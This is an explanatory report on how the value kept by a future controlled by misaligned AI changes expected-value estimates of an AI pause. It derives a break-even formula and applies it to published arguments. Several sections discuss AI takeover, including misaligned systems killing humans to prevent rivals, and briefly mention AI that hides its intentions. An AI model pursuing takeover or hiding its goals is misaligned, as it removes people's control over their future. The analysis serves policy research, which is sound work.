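# How the value kept by misaligned futures changes cost-benefit estimates of an AI pause

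## What does a cost-benefit estimate of an AI pause compare?

An AI pause is a deliberate delay in building the most capable AI. Its supporters mostly want time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intended, before somebody builds a system too powerful to correct. A cost-benefit estimate weighs two effects of waiting. A pause may lower the chance that AI with the wrong goals ends up in control of the long-run future, but it also postpones whatever good advanced AI would bring and leaves civilisation exposed to other dangers for longer. Analysts usually measure both effects in one unit, the expected value of everything that happens from now on, which may cover billions of years.

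On that scale, the answer depends on how good or bad a future controlled by misaligned AI would be. Most estimates assume it would be worth almost nothing. This report first covers the size of the delays under discussion, then a 2003 argument about space colonisation where this assumption is easiest to see.

### How long a pause people have in mind

In 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, but by September 2026 he wanted a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 2023 nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He thought the models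 were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently on their own, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He finds current models far more instructive, and wrote that delaying dangerously capable models by "an extra year or two" could make a serious disaster much less likely if developers spent the time on alignment.

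Amodei does not call pacing a pause. In his words, pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". For a cost-benefit estimate, the choice of word matters less than T, the delay in years before the most capable AI arrives, because a slowdown can cause such a delay just as a halt can.

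T can differ a good deal from the length of the measure that produces it. In the November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a quantitative model of AI development, estimated the resulting delays in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). On generous assumptions about its coverage, the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day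 rule, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He estimated that the six-week postponement would cause a delay of two or three days, because research goes on in the meantime. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted someone who co-wrote his group's *AI 2040* plan and wanted superintelligence to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" to develop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, proposes a longer delay. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would forbid any training run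 above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and hold off superintelligence for "potentially decades". They doubt that one country could achieve much alone. A halt in the United States might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a halt by both countries without global enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years.

So T lies somewhere between a few days and a few decades, with Amodei's year or two in between.

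### Bostrom's argument about delay and risk

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. Almost all of it is currently going to waste, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost by delaying its use. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. He cited one estimate that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and another that a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated human minds running at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

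Readers who doubt that a computer could host a person can use a smaller estimate. If each star supports only 10¹⁰ biological humans, roughly the Earth's present population, the supercluster holds 10²³ of them, and each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives.

Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, though he acknowledges that these numbers alone seem to favour moving as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades, the most that people could realistically cause, would waste only a tiny fraction of the endowment. The whole endowment would be lost in an existential disaster, meaning one that stops civilisation from ever leaving Earth. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

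He does not show the division, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the endowment yields value evenly over one billion years, a year's delay forfeits one billionth of the total. A percentage point of probability on the whole future is worth one hundredth of the total, or 10 million years of delay. He writes "over" because galaxies last for several billion years, which makes the figure higher. Contributors to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, likewise argue that the loss from delay is enormous as a count of lives but tiny as a fraction of what remains.

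By this calculation, a two-year pause breaks even if it lowers existential risk by one chance in 500 million, and a ten-year pause does so at one in 100 million. Nobody can measure risks that finely, so the length of the pause makes little difference, and what matters is whether a pause lowers existential risk or raises it. This is why Bostrom could reduce a utilitarian's whole duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" However, he counts only wasted resources as the loss from delay. The annual loss is larger if one also counts the chance that a war or a pandemic ends civilisation during the pause.

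### The ethics behind the sum

The first moral premise Bostrom states is that welfare adds up, so a happy life counts just as much however many other happy lives exist. Someone who thinks the trillionth good life adds much less than the first will care far less about the size of the endowment. Bostrom's argument also works with a weaker premise, that some significant part of value keeps growing with the number of people, whether that value lies in happiness or in things like friendship, character or beauty.

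He also assumes that a good counts the same whenever it occurs. He says his conclusion would survive some discounting of later goods, but the discounting would have to be slight. With a constant discount of 1% a year, a year's delay loses about 1% of the total value, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a pause of about one year, down from 10 million.

The most disputed premise is that future people count, including those who will exist only if things go well. On a "person-affecting" view, we have obligations mainly to people who already exist or will exist in any case, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Bostrom puts this loss at some 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He calls it a large disaster, but of the same order as poverty, hunger and disease. He adds that if people now living have even a 1% chance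 of surviving long enough to enjoy what advanced technology could bring, they too may have an astronomical stake in the future. Speed then matters again because they die while they wait, and they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a global catastrophe. Amodei has a version of this in mind when he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom returned to the person-affecting case in a 2026 paper, which gives very different answers from the calculation above.

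None of these premises determines whose welfare counts toward the total. Bostrom's larger figure, 10²⁹ lives per second, includes only minds that run on computers. Anyone who accepts it cannot dismiss a future populated by AI just because its inhabitants would not be biological.

### Three outcomes under one word

Both of Bostrom's early papers on existential risk define it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his 2003 calculation, the bad outcome is "failure to colonize at all", which leaves the endowment unused, and the goal is to raise the probability that colonisation eventually happens. The 10-million-year figure therefore depends on the bad outcome being worth roughly zero, because a percentage point of probability is worth a full hundredth of the total only if failure is worth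 nothing.

That sum is right for an asteroid, but much less obviously right for AI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the disasters he called bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth suddenly goes extinct. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Everybody dies, but the machine is itself an intelligence that came from Earth. It has no reason to stop at the solar system and might well colonise the supercluster. The result can still count as existential under the second half of the definition, as a drastic loss of potential. But that is a judgement about how little the machine's future is worth, and it needs its own argument.

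The word "catastrophe" covers at least three different endings.

Extinction with no successor leaves nobody to use the endowment, so the value of that future is about zero unless a civilisation from elsewhere reaches the same stars. An engineered virus or a nuclear war might cause such an extinction, and both are on Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks. Slowing AI down does not directly prevent this, and may prolong the exposure if advanced technology would have supplied the defences. Bostrom expected, for example, that medical nanotechnology could one day end the worry about biological weapons.

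In a misaligned future, AI systems whose goals differ from the ones people meant to give them control what happens in the long run. Humans may be dead or powerless. Scher and colleagues think extinction is plausible in this case, either because the AIs want to prevent rivals from being built or as a side effect of their other activities. Human extinction caused by AI usually belongs in this category rather than the previous one, because the AIs survive and can use the endowment. A pause is mainly meant to make misaligned futures less likely.

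In permanent stagnation, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but never develop much further or leave Earth. Bostrom called this a "crunch" in 2002. Its value on his scale is above zero but tiny, because 10¹⁰ people around one star are a ten-trillionth of the 10²³ that the supercluster could hold. A pause that never ended could cause this stagnation.

Published estimates of AI risk seldom separate the probability of a misaligned future from its value. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. Neither figure measures the probability of a misaligned future or what such a future would be worth.

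### The retained share

That second unknown is the retained share, *v*, which is the value of a misaligned future divided by the value of a human-directed one, meaning a future steered by people or by AI acting on their behalf. A misaligned future is worthless at *v* = 0, as in Bostrom's calculation, and as good as a human-directed one at *v* = 1. A negative share means a future worse than an empty universe, for instance one with a great deal of suffering, and a share above 1 means that the AIs would do better than we would. Each percentage point of takeover risk that a pause removes is therefore worth 1 − *v* times what Bostrom's figure implies.

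Better forecasts alone would not settle the disagreement about *v*, which is partly about the AIs and partly about people. Bostrom thought it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living, because any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide at least minimally good conditions. A machine civilisation would have the same ability but might not want to use it, and it is unclear whether the machines would have any experiences that could be good or bad. Because *v* is a ratio, it also depends on how well people would use the endowment themselves. If they would use it poorly, the denominator is smaller and the same misaligned future keeps a larger share of the value.

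## How does the value kept by a misaligned future change the sum?

Let a human-directed future be worth 1 and a misaligned future be worth *v*. Every other quantity is then a fraction of what people would achieve if they stayed in charge. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the long-run future will be one of these two and that a delay reduces its value by the same fraction in either case.

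### The formula

Suppose developers go ahead without a pause. With probability *p*, AI systems with the wrong goals take control and the future is worth *v*. With probability 1 − *p* they do not, and it is worth 1. The expected value is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *v*, which simplifies:

Value of going ahead = 1 − p(1 − v)

In words, the future starts at 1 and loses 1 − *v* if a takeover happens, which has probability *p*.

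A pause of T years lowers the takeover probability from *p* to *p*′ and reduces the future's value by a fraction *c* for each year, leaving 1 − *c*T of the original value.

Value of pausing = (1 − cT)(1 − p′(1 − v))

The break-even pause is the T at which these two values are equal. Writing Δ*p* for *p* − *p*′ and solving for T gives:

T\* = Δp(1 − v) / (c[1 − p′(1 − v)])

The numerator is the gain from lower risk, and dividing by *c* converts that gain into years. Waiting loses a fraction of the value of the future after the pause, and the square bracket corrects for that value being a little less than 1 because some risk remains. When the remaining risk is small, or *v* is close to 1, the bracket is close to 1 and the break-even pause is roughly Δ*p*(1 − *v*)/*c*.

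The factor (1 − *v*) is there because removing a percentage point of takeover risk replaces a 1% chance of a future worth *v* with a 1% chance of a future worth 1. The gain is therefore 0.01 × (1 − *v*), which is small if the misaligned future would have kept most of the value.

In the short version of the formula, cutting 1 − *v* to a tenth shortens the break-even pause as much as a tenfold rise in the annual loss *c*. Bostrom's break-even pause of 10 million years assumes an annual loss of one billionth. With a retained share of 0.99, it falls to 100,000 years, which is still longer than any pause anyone has proposed. The retained share therefore matters for real decisions only if a year's delay loses far more than the value of the wasted starlight.

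### An example with 20% and 10%

Suppose a pause would cut the takeover probability from 20% to 10%. If an aligned future is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth nothing, going ahead is worth 0.80 and pausing is worth 0.90 before subtracting the losses from delay. The pause stops being worthwhile once those losses reach 0.10, or 11.1% of the 0.90.

If misaligned futures keep half the value, expected value is 0.90 without the pause and 0.95 with it, so the pause breaks even at a loss of only 5.3%. If they keep 90% of the value, the figures are 0.98 and 0.99, and the pause breaks even at a loss of 1.0%. The pause reduces the risk by the same amount in all three cases.

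An annual loss of 1%, chosen only because it makes the arithmetic easy, turns these percentages into about eleven years, five years and one year. Amodei's "extra year or two" would then pass easily at *v* = 0, and a two-year delay would fail at *v* = 0.9. (If each year takes 1% of whatever is left, rather than 1% of the original total, the longest of the three rises from 11.1 to 11.7 years. The difference is negligible for short pauses.)

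### Worthless, equal, better and worse than nothing

At *v* = 0 the factor (1 − *v*) equals 1 and makes no difference, as in Bostrom's calculation.

At *v* = 1, the break-even pause is zero. A misaligned future is worth as much as an aligned one, so a pause loses value and gains none, however much it lowers the risk of misalignment.

If *v* is above 1, lowering the takeover risk reduces the expected value. With *v* = 1.5 and the same two probabilities, going ahead is worth 1.10 and pausing is worth 1.05 before subtracting any loss from delay. The formula gives a negative number of years, so no pause is worthwhile.

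The gain from pausing grows without limit as *v* falls below zero. If a misaligned future is as bad as a human-directed one is good (*v* = −1), going ahead is worth 0.6 and pausing is worth 0.8, so pausing breaks even if it loses 25% of the future's value. At *v* = −4, going ahead has an expected value of zero, the same as an empty universe, and people should accept any delay that leaves some chance of a good future. For a takeover probability *p*, going ahead has zero expected value at *v* = 1 − 1/*p*. Below *v* = −9, even the future after the pause has a negative expected value, and the formula breaks down because it counts losing part of that future as an improvement.

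The negative range can matter even if most misaligned futures are not this bad, because *v* is an average over everything that misaligned AIs might do. A few terrible outcomes can lower that average a lot.

### Where the probabilities come from

The formula takes Δ*p* as given, but it depends on how long the pause lasts and what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a growing stock of computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Existing models pose some danger every month they operate, and each step to a stronger model adds more. Slowing down adds months without reducing the number of steps, so by itself it increases exposure to danger. It helps only if safety research makes each remaining month and step less dangerous. A pause that produced no such research could leave *p*′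 higher than *p*.

Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a laboratory working at full speed has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of its AI. Gan then considers a rule under which the laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows its original development path up to a year late. Because computing power quadruples each year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety research. The risk falls to 8%, provided safety research is at least as productive as the rule requires. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan describes the scenario's inputs as judgements.

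Gan reports the remaining risk and the cost to customers separately and does not convert one into the other. If his catastrophe is a misaligned future, the formula gives the largest loss from delay that the fall in risk justifies. For a fall from 75% to 8%, that limit is 73% of the future's value at *v* = 0, 35% at *v* = 0.5, 6.8% at *v* = 0.9 and 0.7% at *v* = 0.99. Even at *v* = 0.9, a one-year delay is easily worthwhile unless that year alone loses more than the 6.8% limit. So a large enough risk reduction can justify a short pause even when misaligned futures keep most of their value, but someone who expects a reduction of only a few percentage points needs to know *v* much more precisely.

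The break-even pause is the longest delay worth accepting for a given risk reduction, but it is rarely the best one. If six months of safety work achieves nearly as much as five years, the other four and a half years delay AI's benefits for almost no added safety, even if a five-year pause is still better than no pause.

### Asteroids and AI

Many writers set *v* to zero without discussing it. In *Better Futures*, for instance, MacAskill (2025) groups human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as "roughly zero-value futures". He defines survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value, so counting takeover as a failure to survive assumes that *v* is close to zero.

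Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that this assumption fits an asteroid but not AI. Barnett favours faster AI development, mainly for its benefits to people alive today. A large enough asteroid would kill everybody and, on his account, also end the chance that complex life evolves again and spreads into space. Deflecting it therefore raises the chance that anyone from Earth ever uses the cosmic endowment. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably keep working afterwards and would probably build their own civilisation, which could eventually colonise the cosmos. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement".

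In terms of the formula, (1 − *v*) drops out for an asteroid and stays in for AI.

The contrast is sound, but it does not cover every way AI could kill everyone. Toby Tremlett points out in a comment on the essay that someone might use AI to develop a biological weapon before any AI could sustain itself. If that weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop too, so this case should be counted like the asteroid. Anyone whose estimate of AI risk includes such cases should average the retained share across all the catastrophes in that estimate. If one AI catastrophe in five left no working machines, and the AIs kept half the value in the other four, the average would be 0.4.

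Barnett also draws a stronger conclusion, that a replacement catastrophe would be "localized", a disaster for the eight billion people alive now but not an astronomical one. As another commenter, Denkenberger, objected, this requires the retained share, *v*, to be almost exactly 1. On Bostrom's smaller estimate, the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Eight billion is less than a ten-trillionth of that, so if a misaligned future is worth even a ten-trillionth less than a human-directed one, the loss outweighs the deaths of everyone now living. Few people who think *v* is high would claim to know it that precisely.

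Barnett replied that Denkenberger assumed that preventing a takeover now would keep humans in control for billions of years. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, prevention only delays the loss by a period that is tiny on an astronomical scale. Unlike the asteroid argument, this one concerns Δ*p*, not *v*. The relevant probability is the chance that the long-run future is misaligned, whenever the takeover happens. A pause that prevents one takeover but leaves a later one just as likely barely changes that probability.

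Denkenberger answered that the stakes remain astronomical unless eventual loss of control is certain, even if its probability is 99%. To test this with the formula, suppose that only one in a hundred of the takeovers a pause prevents stays prevented, so that the risk in the earlier example falls from 20% to 19.9% instead of 10%. At *v* = 0, the pause is then worthwhile if it loses less than about 0.125% of the future's value. If each year of delay loses one billionth of that value, a pause of more than a million years is still justified, and Denkenberger is right. If each year loses 1%, only about six weeks are justified. The disagreement therefore depends on the annual loss at least as much as on who eventually controls the universe.

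Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because faster medical progress might have saved nearly a billion people who would die in that decade. He bases these judgements on people alive today rather than the value of the whole future, but if they came from the formula, they would put *c*/(1 − *v*) between 0.1% and 10% a year. That range fits either a moderate annual loss with a low retained share or a small annual loss with a high one.

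### Reworking a calculation from 2024

In 2024 a defender of the PauseAI movement, which campaigns to halt the development of more capable AI, published an expected-value calculation meant to settle the question of a pause for anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more. The calculation compares reaching superintelligence by 2034 with delaying it until 2100.

The author gave AI a 50% chance of going well by 2034, a figure he considered generous to optimists, and a 70% chance by 2100. He measured value in dollars, with zero for a world in which AI never surpasses human intelligence. A good outcome by 2034 was worth $10²⁶, roughly the annual output of a trillion present-day Earths. A bad outcome was worth −$10¹⁸, for the loss of a trillion future lives at a million dollars each. He subtracted $10²⁴, or 1%, from a good outcome that arrived in 2100, to account for 66 more years of preventable disease,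 death and suffering.

The total therefore came to about $5 × 10²⁵ for going ahead and about $7 × 10²⁵ for waiting. He concluded that no reasonable choice of numbers would reverse the result.

The pause lowers the takeover probability from 50% to 30%. The 66-year delay loses 1% of the value, or about 0.015% a year. The retained share is −10¹⁸ divided by 10²⁶, or minus one hundred-millionth, which is effectively zero. Going ahead is therefore worth 0.50, and waiting is worth 0.70 × 0.99, or 0.69. Waiting would break even at a loss of 28.6%, which at the same yearly rate would take a delay of nearly 1,900 years.

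One commenter denied that a future controlled by something like a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal, would be worth nothing. He argued that if such agents filled the universe, even a little value in each would add up to a great deal. He wrote that only caution about the foundations of ethics kept him from valuing them as much as humans, or more. He suggested a different scale, with 0 for a dead universe, 100 to 1,100 for one filled with paperclip makers, 1,000 to 1,100 for a good human future and −10,000 for one full of suffering. On that scale, the paperclip future keeps from about a tenth to slightly more than all of the value of a good human future.

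A low retained share, *v*, changes the result very little. With *v* = 0.1, going ahead is worth 0.55 and waiting is worth 0.72. With *v* = 0.5, the values are 0.75 and 0.84, and even at 0.9 waiting is slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95. Going ahead is better only when *v* exceeds about 0.95. At 1.1, the top of the commenter's range, going ahead is worth 1.05 and waiting 1.02. The author replied that the two disagreed about how good the paperclip scenario was, and that someone who thought it good could use the calculation to justify rushing.

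However, the commenter's figure for the worst case weakens his own conclusion. On his scale, a universe full of suffering has a retained share of about −10. Even if every other misaligned future were as good as a human-directed one, a chance of just under half a percent that a misaligned future would be full of suffering would bring the average back down to 0.95, and the 66-year delay would break even again.

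The result is robust mostly because the calculation assumes that delay loses very little of the future's value. If the loss were 1% a year, a 66-year wait would lose 66% of that value, and going ahead would be better even if misaligned futures were worthless. The commenter's other objection concerns the size of this loss. He thought the baseline ignored the possibility that civilisation would permanently collapse if it never developed greater intelligence. The author expected the world to keep improving until 2100 and doubted that adding such a risk would affect the result.

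If misaligned futures are worthless, the 66-year pause is better than not pausing as long as the chance of collapse during the delay is below about 28%. That limit falls to about 11% if misaligned futures retain half the value of an aligned one, and to 1.1% if they retain 90%. Someone who accepts both of the commenter's points, a high retained share and a small chance of collapse, can reject the pause while agreeing with its author that it would cut the risk of AI going wrong from 50% to 30%.

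## How much is lost for each year of delay?

The annual loss, *c*, is the sum of several largely unrelated losses. While people wait, galaxies drift out of reach and stars burn down. A war or pandemic might end civilisation during the pause. The people who eventually settle other stars may also want different things from people alive now. A pause might also never end, but that risk comes with the decision to pause and does not build up evenly each year, so it belongs outside *c*.

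### Galaxies that drift out of reach

In *Astronomical waste*, a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2013) put the physical loss at no more than about one part in 10 billion a year. The universe has existed for more than 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if natural processes were destroying its value much faster than that. If they had destroyed a millionth of it every year, almost nothing would remain. This is a rule of thumb and could mislead anyone who lived at an unusual moment, but it seems consistent with the astronomy. According to the EA Forum wiki's summary of the post, space expands and stars burn down slowly enough to fit the estimate.

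The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, supplies the figures for a direct check. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal sent from Earth today can never reach a galaxy that now lies more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the fraction of volume lost is three times the fraction of radius lost:

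3 × (1 / 16,500,000,000) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

Ord estimates that each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and about three move out of reach each year. His figure is nearly twice Christiano's, but the difference is too small to affect any decision about a pause.

Light that left our location at the Big Bang can eventually reach regions now 62.9 billion light years away, so the reachable volume has shrunk by about 98% since then. The average loss over those 13.8 billion years is similar, at about three parts in 10 billion of the remaining volume each year.

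Delay would matter only on far longer timescales. By Ord's estimates, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years would lose 2%, and a billion years would lose about 20%. Slower ships could reach fewer galaxies but would lose the same share of them each year. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but the radius of their reach would also shrink a tenth as fast. Ships slower than about 0.2% of light speed might never escape the Milky Way. Cosmic expansion would then not reduce what they could reach, because gravity holds the galaxy together.

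These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled. Without acceleration, light could eventually reach any galaxy, and less would be lost to expansion than he calculates.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, agrees with Bostrom that only the relative loss matters, even though losing three galaxies a year sounds like a reason to hurry. Using Ord's figure changes Bostrom's 10 million years to 50 million.

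### Dying of something else while waiting

Background risk, *r*, is the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation and leaves no successor. A takeover reduces the value of the future by 1 − *v*, but this kind of extinction removes everything the future would have been worth after the pause, including the value of any misaligned future that might have followed.

The table shows how many percentage points of takeover risk a pause must remove to offset one added percentage point of extinction risk, assuming a 10% takeover risk after the pause.

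| Retained share (*v*) | Takeover risk that offsets one point of extinction risk |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 points |
| 0 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1.9 points |
| 0.9 | 9.9 points |
| 0.99 | 99.9 points |

At *v* = 0, takeover and extinction are about equally bad, and a pause that removes ten points of takeover risk is worthwhile if it adds less than about eleven points of extinction risk. At *v* = 0.9, the limit is only one point. Someone who expects misaligned AI to keep most of the value should therefore worry much more about nuclear war and pandemics during a pause, because even a misaligned civilisation would be better than none. If *v* is negative, extinction is better than takeover.

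Valuing extinction at exactly zero may be slightly too low. Ord estimates in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion years, which might be long enough for another intelligent species to evolve. If one appeared after 100 million years, it could still reach about 98% of the galaxies that are reachable today. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the remaining calculations keep the value at zero.

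Only extinction, or a collapse with no recovery, counts towards *r*. A war that killed billions would be horrific, but if the survivors rebuilt within 10,000 years, the delay would lose about two millionths of the cosmic endowment on Ord's figures.

### Published estimates of background risk

The evidence on extinction risk is strongest for natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Ord, 2024) puts the risk of natural extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been about 13%. Humanity's record may be biased, since only survivors can look back on one, so the record of other species is a useful check. Typical mammal species last about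 10,000 centuries.

That record doesn't show how dangerous nuclear weapons or engineered viruses are, because both are less than a century old. Estimates that include these dangers rely on judgement, and they differ enormously.

One contributor to *the discount rate is not zero*, an EA Forum discussion, guesses that the chance of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in 10 million, or one in 100 million a year. The EA Forum's wiki illustrates its argument with a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe per decade, or one in 10,000 a year, but this figure does not come from a study. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.2% a year over the 80 years from 2020.

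| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate | Loss over a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to *the discount rate is not zero* | Human extinction | 0.000001% | 0.00001% |
| Ord, fossil record | Natural extinction only | Below 0.001% | Below 0.01% |
| EA Forum wiki | Illustrative existential risk | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Ord's total to 2100 | All existential risk, AI included | About 0.2% | About 2% |

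The last figure is best read as an upper bound, since it includes the danger from AI, which a pause is supposed to reduce, and catastrophes that people would survive. The lowest figure looks hard to defend with much confidence, because it requires near certainty that no arsenal or pathogen built in the next decade could kill everyone. A ten-year loss of between 0.01% and 1% seems reasonable to plan with. If a pause removed ten percentage points of takeover risk, a 1% loss would cancel less than a tenth of the gain at *v* = 0 but nearly all of it at *v* = 0.9.

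### Does delay add to the danger?

Multiplying a yearly rate by the length of a pause assumes that the danger builds up with time. Ord's essay on progress explains when that assumption is wrong.

He imagines a burst of progress that moves science, the economy, culture and moral norms a year ahead of where they would have been. If quality of life generally rises over time, its curve shifts a year earlier, and people reach each improvement sooner. Economists usually count this as a lasting benefit. But the curve must end at some point, and the effect of the shift depends on what ends it.

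If something external, such as the death of the sun, ends humanity on a fixed date, shifting the curve skips a year at today's quality and adds a year at the final quality, which is probably much higher. If humanity instead invents something that destroys it, faster progress also brings that invention forward, so people skip a year at today's quality without gaining one at the end. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album whose quality steadily improves.

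A pause in all progress would reverse both results. If humanity's end date is fixed, each year of delay removes a year from the best part of the future. If an invention ends humanity, each year of delay postpones that invention, and people gain an extra year at today's quality of life.

Even if the end date is fixed, a year of delay loses little when that date is far away. If every year is equally valuable, losing one year out of a million, the typical lifespan of a species, loses a millionth of the total value, and losing one out of a billion loses a billionth. Ord adds that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end date is fixed is enough to make faster progress good on average. He does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress.

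In a footnote, Ord uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and transition risk. People face a state risk for as long as they remain in a dangerous situation, so every extra year adds to it. They face a transition risk when they take a particular step, such as deploying a new technology, and they face it once, whenever they take that step. Most real dangers don't fit either category exactly. The effect of delay on background risk therefore depends on how much of the danger builds up each year and how much comes from particular steps.

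The risk from asteroids clearly accumulates over time, and each year of delay adds a full year of natural risk, which is below one in 100,000. Ord lists nuclear war among the dangers that progress brings, but now that the weapons exist, each year with missiles ready to launch is another chance for them to be used. Settling other planets would help to end that exposure, because a disaster on one planet would no longer kill everybody. If advanced AI would bring settlement closer, each year of pause adds a year of nuclear risk.

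Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. Ord's thought experiment moves every technology together, but an AI pause delays only AI. If advances in biology keep making dangerous viruses cheaper to build, the yearly risk may rise during the pause, and civilisation will face it without the defences AI might have provided. But if attackers could build such a virus only with AI's help, the pause postpones the danger as well as the defences. That risk belongs with the risks from AI, and counting it again in *r* would exaggerate how much is lost by waiting.

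Ord's essay therefore gives a reason to use a figure below the 0.2% ceiling. Natural risks certainly add up with each year of delay, but they are tiny. Most of the larger risks come from technology, and only some of those grow with delay. Contributors to the EA Forum wiki also think new technologies pose most existential risk.

### A pause that never ends

In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits on advanced AI that had no fixed expiry date and delayed its spread by more than ten years. He did not mean that all such limits would last forever. Governments might pass an open-ended ban, extend a temporary one, or make the rules too strict for anyone to meet. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States, building nuclear plants stayed legal, but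 capacity has barely grown since 1990.

Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974. Barnett saw two reasons why an AI pause might not. Nobody knew how to prove that a system was safe, especially one that might hide its intentions, so a rule requiring proof could block development for decades. Computing power would also keep growing during the pause, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability. A longer pause would mean a bigger jump, which would give governments another reason to keep the pause in place.

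His critics mostly disputed what would follow. One commenter thought that countries would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than accept the worldwide surveillance needed to enforce it forever, and that a temporary pause could still do good. Another wanted to permanently restrict dangerous systems but allow any that experts found safe, much as governments banned nuclear tests but not nuclear power. A third thought that even a 20% chance of becoming fairly sure that AI would be safe would justify decades of waiting.

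Barnett's own figures support the first reply. He estimated in 2023 that a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which might one day be enough for human-level AI, cost about $1 million. Computing prices had halved every two or three years since 1945, and better algorithms were reducing the computation needed even faster. He concluded that only something like a global police state could maintain a ban for more than a few decades. A permanent pause therefore looks unlikely, but a pause that broke down could cause other problems, such as development by the least careful country. In the formula, those problems would raise *p*′, the takeover risk that remains after the pause, rather than count as permanent stagnation.

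A permanent pause would mean permanent stagnation, which is worth almost nothing on the scale used here. Let *q* be the extra chance of permanence that a pause creates. This risk multiplies the value of pausing by 1 − *q*, however short the pause was meant to be, so it makes sense to treat it as a one-time loss. A 1% chance of permanence loses 1% of the future's value whether the planned pause is six months or ten years, and the ordinary losses from each year of delay are added to that.

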